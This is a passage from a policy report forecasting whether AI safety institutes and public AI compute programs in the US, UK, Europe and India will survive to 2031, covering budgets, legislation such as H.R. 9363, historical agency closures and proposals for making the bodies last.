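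Like the AI Safety Institute, the pilot continued after Trump revoked Biden's order. In September 2025 NSF invited bids for a permanent operations centre, and a year later it chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with a similar centre in Texas. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch 2026) reports an award of $35 million over five years. By then the pilot had connected about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states with AI resources.

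The award to operate the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pays people to coordinate the resource, run its website and help its users, but it does not pay for research or infrastructure, according to GrantExec's summary of the terms, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The award is $7 million a year, while the task force thought the whole resource would need about $430 million a year. The chips have to come from other federal programs and more than 25 private partners. In August 2026, NSF also announced a separate $100 million program for state and regional AI infrastructure hubs, which would spread computing and its political supporters more widely.

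In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to put the resource into statute. Obernolte, who sponsored this bill too, told colleagues he feared that advanced AI research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies", Roll Call reported. The bill was one of the eleven that had not reached the House floor by mid-September. The unanimous vote suggests that neither party wants to close the resource, but it is much weaker evidence that either would fund it.

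The program's stated purpose shifted slightly after the change of president. NSF now describes the resource as a contribution to American leadership in science and technology, and the new centre's deputy director calls it specifically aligned with the Genesis Mission, Trump's program for AI in science. Interpretability, security and trust remain among its official goals. A program that can keep the same users and most of the same tasks under a new president has an advantage over one that must be rebuilt.

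### The Genesis Mission and its borrowed money

Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. In the order he described a global race for AI dominance, in which China is the main American rival. The mission aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The mission would combine the government's supercomputers, laboratories and data in one research platform. Later orders added goals in quantum computing.

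The mission had no defined budget when it began. Its sums since then are large but differ greatly in kind.

| Sum | Source | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| More than $5 billion | About 15 federal agencies | Commitments from the agencies' own budgets |
| $2.5 billion | Companies | Computing time, access to models and other support |
| $1.2 billion | White House request for fiscal 2027 | Money for a new AI and quantum office, which Congress has not accepted |
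| Up to about $468 million | Senate committee draft for fiscal 2027 | A ceiling for work in three Energy Department offices |

Most of these figures come from *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). The largest figure is the least reliable guide to the mission's future. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the agencies' money will come from NASA, NSF and others while total federal research funding is due to fall. An agency that redirects existing grants towards AI can redirect them again under the next president.

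The $1.2 billion was the main test, because it would have paid for several AI supercomputers. The White House proposed taking the money from unspent funds that Congress provided in a 2021 infrastructure law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). The same budget would have cut the department's Office of Science, which funds much of American physics, by $1.1 billion. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, has disputed reports that he is diverting research money to it, but members of Congress could see both the $1.2 billion and the cut in the same request.

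According to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the House committee gave the new office no money but gave the Office of Science $275 million more than the year before, including an increase for the branch that already runs scientific supercomputers. The House was willing to pay for computing, but through the organisation that had been buying it for years. The Energy Department operated the three fastest supercomputers in the world in November 2025, and Congress has paid to replace such machines under presidents of both parties.

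Congress had not passed the department's fiscal 2027 funding by late November, and the continuing resolution that keeps its laboratories open runs out on 11 December. The Senate draft would provide about 39 percent of what the White House wanted for the new office.

A growing number of organisations have a reason to defend the Genesis Mission. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026), the mission had chosen 297 projects by October, from a competition that drew applications from all 50 states. Twelve larger projects chosen that month share $159 million, or about $13 million each, which a university would notice losing. Around 70 organisations have joined the mission's consortium, up from about 40 in July.

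Gil says the mission will take a decade and cannot reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own". He has a practical reason to say so, since the executive order depends on Trump, who leaves office in January 2029, almost seven years before the ten years are up.

### Promises in Europe and India

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion plan for AI gigafactories in February 2025. Each of the four or five sites would have about 100,000 advanced AI chips and would let Europeans train very large models without relying on American data centres. By June, consortia had proposed 76 projects in 16 countries. The Commission planned to open the formal competition at the end of 2025 but postponed it to 2026. No site had won funding when member governments approved the plan's legal basis in January 2026.

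The plan needs more private money than the headline suggests. Under the Commission's proposal, the EU would pay up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment and host countries would match it, leaving about two-thirds to investors. Investors will ask whether a site can attract paying customers, which gets harder the longer the project is delayed. Epoch AI's list of the largest AI data centers shows that one American site already had the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024, and another had 300,000 by June 2025. A site with 100,000 newer chips would have more computing power than one with 100,000 H100s, but the capacity of the largest site has been doubling every seven months.

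Europe has delivered smaller machines. JUPITER, its first exascale computer, opened in Germany in September 2025 and cost about €500 million, shared between the EU and German governments. EuroHPC, the joint body that helped buy it, has existed since 2018 and has its members' funding and a stock of earlier machines. JUPITER had a weaker political rationale than the gigafactories, but it had a budget and an experienced buyer.

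Europe can also achieve only partial independence at best. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, which explains why Europe worries about dependence. A gigafactory in Europe would keep data and machines under European law, but it would not help much if Washington restricted sales of the next generation of chips, since American companies design most of them.

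India chose to rent computing capacity. Narendra Modi's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with about ₹104 billion ($1.25 billion) over five years. The government budgeted ₹5.5 billion for the first financial year and later cut that to ₹1.7 billion. It budgeted ₹20 billion for the second and cut that to ₹8 billion. The revised total for the two years was about 38 percent of the amount budgeted and less than a tenth of the five-year commitment.

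The program aimed for 10,000 chips and had arranged access to about 38,000 by late 2025. It exceeded its target because private companies own the machines and the government subsidises users' fees. The companies therefore bear most of the loss when chips age. But this design also makes the program easy to cut, because ministers can reduce the subsidy in any annual budget without the embarrassment of an unfinished building.

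### Is public computing too small to matter?

Critics can argue that private spending has made all these programs marginal. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company would spend the Senate's annual ceiling for the Genesis Mission in between four and five days. According to Epoch AI, five large American cloud companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

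This argument is nearly decisive if the purpose is to compete with those companies. No program described here could buy enough chips to do that, and the hardware calculation shows that one large purchase would not be enough.

Obernolte's case for universities does not require them to compete with companies like Anthropic. A group that wants to check a company's published result, study how a model works internally or train a small model on medical images needs a tiny fraction of the computing power Anthropic uses, but that may still be more than a university can buy. A public program can also choose projects for their scientific merit, whereas a cloud company sells to whoever pays.

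This reply supports paying for researchers' computing time, whoever owns the machine. Vouchers for commercial clouds would be enough, and India's subsidies come close to that. Public ownership needs a further reason, such as keeping sensitive data in government hands or guaranteeing access if a supplier or a foreign government cuts it off. NSF's reliance on donated resources shows the risk of not owning a machine, because a company short of chips has good reason to cut donations before it turns away customers.

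There is still little evidence for the universities' case. The 900 American teams show that researchers want the resource, but some of them might have found computing power elsewhere. Comparing their later work with that of similar applicants whom NSF turned down would provide better evidence, which the resource's supporters could show Congress when they ask for the chips.

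## What does the record predict for AI safety institutes and compute programs?

The American and British AI institutes will be eight years old by December 2031, so the next five years fall within their first dozen years, when American governments have been most likely to close or rebuild an agency.

The earlier estimate for a young body of unknown quality, a risk of 4 to 7 percent a year, gives a rough starting point. Over five years it compounds to

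1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.18 and 1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 0.30.

So between 18 and 30 percent of such bodies would lose their separate identity by the end of 2031, many through mergers that leave the work intact. Where that range applies, the percentages in the table start from it and are adjusted for each body's circumstances. All are inferences from the survival studies and the historical cases, and most could reasonably be ten points higher or lower.

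| Body | Part | Outcome by December 2031 | Inferred chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US center | Organisation | Still a distinct unit of the Commerce Department | 55% |
| US center | Budget | At least $20 million in fiscal 2031, for it or its successor | 60% |
| US center | Mandate | Substantially rewritten at least once more | 75% |
| US center | Work | Government specialists still test new models before release | 85% |
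| UK institute | Organisation | Still a distinct body | 75% |
| UK institute | Budget | At least £60 million in 2031/32 | 70% |
| UK institute | Mandate | A legal power, held by it or by ministers, to test models without a company's consent | 55% |
| UK institute | Work | Still tests leading American models before release | 80% |
| Public compute | Organisation | Edinburgh still houses a national supercomputer | 90% |
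| Public compute | Budget | Congress gives the US research resource the $430 million a year its planners wanted | 10% |
| Public compute | Mandate | The Genesis Mission keeps its name and its ten-year goal | 30% |
| Public compute | Work | American researchers still get computing time through the research resource | 80% |

### Reasons for the forecasts

The remaining 45 percent for the American center consists of 35 percent for absorption by another body and 10 percent for closure without a successor. The total exceeds the historical range because the center has no statute, which was associated with about twice the risk in Lewis's data, and because three bills would create a regulator in the same department that could use its staff. Outright closure is much less likely because the Trump administration had good opportunities to close the center and did not, and the party that founded it will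 control Congress from January.

Congress has been more generous to the center's parent agency, NIST, than to the center. According to Federal Budget IQ, the statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 spending law set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI research and a maximum of $10 million for work through the center. NIST as a whole received $1.85 billion, $492 million more than the White House had requested. Doubling the center's money would take about half a percent of NIST's total. Supporters of a Senate bill to codify the center can also cite the British institute, which has ten times the staff and funding, according to one supporter's statement collected by Senator Young's office. But the center's maximum was the same in 2024 and did not rise after a summer of AI incidents, so the inferred chance of a doubling is only 60 percent.

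The center's mandate is likely to change again because a new president takes office in January 2029 and Congress may rewrite it sooner. The testing itself looks more likely to last, since both Biden's and Trump's officials wanted to know whether models could help with cyber attacks and biological weapons. The inferred chance that the government will publish the results regularly is no better than even.

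For the British institute, the rate that Greasley and Hanretty found for arm's-length bodies would imply about a 32 percent chance of ending in five years. The chance inferred here is lower, at 25 percent, because the institute has users across government and has just moved closer to the prime minister. Merger into a larger body accounts for 20 of those 25 percentage points. The next general election, which Britain must hold by August 2029, could still threaten the institute, because new ministers have tended to replace agencies that earlier ministers created. Funding is also uncertain, because the institute's published budget ends in March 2030 and a later spending review will set the figure for 2031/32. The government added £120 million during a period of alarm and may not do so again once the alarm has passed.

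The forecast for Edinburgh rests on the three successive national supercomputers it has hosted since 2007, under both main parties. The American research resource has a shorter history, and the five-year award for its operations center runs out around September 2031. *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026) notes that universities in San Diego and Austin will run the center jointly, which gives it a home in both California and Texas. Its parent, the National Science Foundation, is in more trouble. COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) shows that the White House asked Congress to cut the foundation's budget from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion, and that the House bill would provide $7 billion. Even under the House bill, the foundation would lose a fifth of its budget. It could still find $7 million a year for coordinators but would struggle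 to find $430 million for chips.

The Genesis Mission depends on an order by President Trump, who leaves office in January 2029. The Energy Department's laboratories will almost certainly still be buying supercomputers in 2031, but the next president has little reason to keep the Genesis Mission name.

### Four events that would change the odds

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports plans for extensive legislation on AI systems and data centres. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) suspects that a law requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models will pass within the first few months of the year. Writing the morning after the election, he put the Democrats at up to 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. With those numbers,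 they would need four Republican senators to reach the sixty votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives, so the outcome depends mainly on whether Trump signs.

Hashim thinks the scale of the defeat makes that more likely. Missile defence is a precedent for a reluctant president signing a bill, though a weak one. Clinton opposed a deployment bill in 1996 and signed another in 1999, but the second set no deployment date and provided no money. The inferred chance that a federal law requiring tests passes by the end of 2028 is 40 percent. If one passes, the chance that the center remains a distinct unit falls to about a third. If none passes, it rises to about 70 percent.

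The organisation could also be closed under a Democratic president in 2029, because a party that returns to power is free to reorganise what it founded. Most of the New Deal bodies that closed did so under the party that had founded them, and Lewis found that the risk was highest when one party held both the White House and Congress.

A serious AI incident would probably bring money, though not always to the institutes. After the incidents of July 2026, the British institute got its £120 million. In Washington that summer, according to a report cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, largely because a researcher at Anthropic had resigned. The American center's budget did not change, and Trump gave the new tasks to other officials.

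The main danger to an institute is an accident involving a model it had tested. In Carpenter and Lewis's theory, politicians close agencies after visible failures, and missing the fault would be such a failure. The British institute could defend itself by pointing to its published warnings, but the American center has stopped publishing its reports, so it would have little to show.

The Synthetic Fuels Corporation lost its purpose when cheaper oil drove away the companies it was meant to subsidise. A fall in AI investment would do less harm to the AI safety institutes, because models already in use would still need testing and layoffs at AI companies would make specialists easier to hire. In a slump, the institutes would therefore be more likely to lose funding than to close.

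If demand for AI fell, the effect on compute programs would depend on who owns the machines. Europe's gigafactories need investors for about two-thirds of their cost, and the American research resource relies on donated capacity, so both would suffer. A government buying its own machine might get more chips for the same price. If companies instead had plenty of customers but could not build data centres, computing time would become scarcer, and donors would probably cut what they give to universities first. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans on data centres could affect about 45 percent of planned American expansion.

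The fourth possibility, that private auditors take over testing, has already begun. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. It proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators.

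A shift of most testing to private auditors is the event most likely to strip the American center of its function without a vote to close it. The Office of Technology Assessment became harder to revive once another agency was doing its job. If the shift happens by 2031, the inferred chance that government specialists still test new models before release drops from 85 to about 60 percent. The center's best protection is work that a private firm cannot easily do, such as tests that draw on classified knowledge of weapons.

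State governments could also take on some of the work. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in 2025, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way the state implements it to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

### Where the historical comparison breaks down

Concern about AI is rising, whereas most of the historical programs had lost their original rationale before governments decided what to do with them. This difference makes the work more likely to continue but does less to protect the organisations doing it. Alvey and the Office of Technology Assessment both closed while their rationales still held, and rising concern about AI has led members of Congress to propose a new regulator that could absorb the center.

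None of the nine programs compared earlier had to ask private companies for access to what it studied. NASA owned its rockets, and the Bureau of Standards could test a battery powder that any motorist could buy. An AI institute can have a full budget, a clear mandate and a good staff and still be unable to work, as the British one was for 17 days in September 2026. Dependence on the companies therefore lowers the forecast for an institute's work. It may slightly raise the forecast for the institute's survival, since a body that cannot compel anyone makes few enemies. This is uncertain, because British regulators, which can compel, faced only about half the risk that bodies representing interest groups did.

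Closing the American center would save only $10 million a year, so a budget crisis by itself is unlikely to end it. But Boin and colleagues found a much higher termination risk among the independent agencies with the smallest budgets. A small body can also be a convenient symbolic target, as the Office of Technology Assessment was for Republicans in 1995. On balance, the institutes' low cost makes gradual decline less likely and sudden closure more likely. Compute programs have the opposite problem, since each new machine is expensive enough for a finance minister to notice.

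The samples are also limited as a guide to five years of AI because most of the agencies in them dealt with subjects that changed slowly. An institute could keep every formal feature it had in 2026, and so be counted as surviving, while testing for dangers that no longer matter.

### Proposals for making the bodies last

Most proposals for protecting the institutes resemble something governments have tried before. The table gives the closest encouraging case and the closest discouraging one.

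| Proposal | Encouraging case | Discouraging case |
|---|---|---|
| Codification | Missile defence after the Acts of 1991 and 1999 | Office of Technology Assessment, still in law with no staff |
| Multi-year money | ESPRIT's budget phases | Synthetic Fuels Corporation, whose funds Congress took back |
| Protected director | National Transportation Safety Board | Trump's dismissals of officials with fixed terms since 2025 |
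| Legal access to models | EU AI Office, though its powers date only from August 2026 | No close case |
| Duty to publish | National Bureau of Standards in the battery dispute | Office of Technology Assessment, closed after some 750 publications |
| Outside users | ESPRIT's research partnerships | Super Collider, despite its many university researchers |

**Codification** has the broadest support. According to MeriTalk, Obernolte's effort builds on the recommendations of a bipartisan task force he co-led in the previous Congress. But a statute may still guarantee little. For example, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), prepared for the committee's vote in June, would place the center in NIST and direct it to evaluate models from the United States and foreign adversaries, but would not require American developers to sign testing agreements.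 It would allow no more than 15 specially recruited technical experts and give the director no power to regulate or enforce. Information that a company supplied could not become public without the company's consent, and no government in the United States could use it to regulate that company's related activities.

This bargain would help the center keep the companies' cooperation, and it probably helped the bill win a unanimous vote. But it would separate the people who find a danger from those who could act on it. If Congress later created a regulator, that regulator could not use what companies had told the center.

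Multi-year funding would probably do more for durability than a statute alone. H.R. 9363 would authorize funding through fiscal 2032, and the larger draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have done so through fiscal 2029, according to FedScoop. Either way, Congress would still decide the actual funding each year, as it did with SDI. The British institute's four-year allocation is closer to ESPRIT's phases, though later ministers can revise it.

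The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency’s AI Mandate* proposes that Congress authorize a foundation to raise extra resources outside the annual budget and spend them more flexibly than NIST can, under strong rules on ethics and oversight. Those rules would matter a great deal because the most likely large donors are AI companies whose models the center tests. Donors can also easily withdraw their support. MCC, a research consortium funded by American computer companies, ended when its members voted to dissolve it.

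Proposals to insulate the director are popular, but the evidence for them is limited. Lewis found only weak signs that fixed terms help an agency last. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such posts. H.R. 9363 would require a qualified director but leave the choice to the commerce secretary, with no fixed term. The bill would give the director influence through a role in any White House process on AI policy and the ability to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That would make the center more useful to a president who wanted its advice, but would not protect it from one who did not.

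A legal right of access to models would address the institutes' dependence on the companies, which is what most separates them from their predecessors. It would also change who supports them, since OpenAI might not ask for more money for a body that could demand a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's warning about capacity applies here too, because a right to test models is of little use without the staff to do it. The best order is therefore to fund the institutes first and give them the power to compel access afterwards. Politicians tend to prefer the reverse because a new power costs nothing in the year they vote for it.

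The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is a good model for a duty to publish. It crashes cars into walls, releases the data and sets national standards, so the public can see what the agency does and carmakers know that buyers will see the results. H.R. 9363 would permit the center's director to publish evaluations but not require it. Publishing everything would be reckless where a report explained how to misuse a model, but the law could require a short public summary of every test, including what the center tested for and whether the developer fixed the problem. Outside scientists could then defend the center as they defended Allen Astin in 1953. Publication alone won't save a body, since the Office of Technology Assessment published its reports and still lost its funding.

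Outside users are harder to legislate for, and probably matter more. The clearinghouse proposal could create such users, though its sponsors argue for it on grounds of independence. If evaluators needed a public body's accreditation to sell their services, they would build their businesses around that accreditation and lose money if the body closed. Patashnik's work on reforms suggests that such investments make a policy last. They would also give evaluators a reason to push for easy standards, so the program could become less rigorous as it gained their support.

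### The case for a fixed end date

All of these proposals assume the bodies should last. By contrast, the last clauses of H.R. 9363 end the center's statute five years after enactment.

The argument for end dates is that a program then stops unless Congress votes to continue it. Congress could have stopped the Clinch River breeder reactor in any of the eight years after its original reasons had lapsed, but that would have taken a majority willing to oppose the contractors. An end date would have left it to the contractors to assemble a majority.

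Japan's Fifth Generation project is the best historical evidence for planned closure. MITI closed the institute in 1995, three years after its original term ended, when ordinary computers had overtaken its specialised logic machines. A permanent institute would have had strong reason to keep defending those machines. Closing it left MITI free to fund a program with different methods. The researchers were on loan from their companies, so they had jobs to return to.

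ESPRIT suggests a milder version, in which the program runs for a fixed term and its sponsors must propose the next one. That suits AI, where nobody can say in 2026 which tests will be worth running in 2031. It also suits compute programs, because machines wear out on a fairly predictable schedule and the government already has to decide whether to replace them.

The argument for setting an end point is weaker for a testing institute. Apollo's task ended with a landing, but no comparable event would show that advanced AI no longer needs testing. Boin and colleagues also found a higher risk of termination among agencies with an expiry date or a limited task, and some of those endings were surely premature. The damage can begin before the end date, as when Alvey's research teams broke up while ministers considered a successor program. AI specialists have better job offers than British computer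 scientists had in 1987, so an institute could lose its best people well before it closes.

A sensible end date would therefore need an early decision and a test of whether the work is finished, and H.R. 9363 has neither. One possible test is whether another body with legal access to models is already doing the same work. If Congress passed the same text in mid-2027, the statute would expire in mid-2032, during a presidential campaign. Congress could go on funding the center under the Commerce Department's general authority, as it does for many lapsed programs. But the promise to keep companies' information confidential might lapse with the statute, and companies could start withholding material months earlier. The bill calls for a yearly report from the commerce secretary but no outside evaluation before the end date. An independent review in the third year, with a vote in the fourth, would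 cost little and would leave the staff a year to find other work if Congress voted against renewal.
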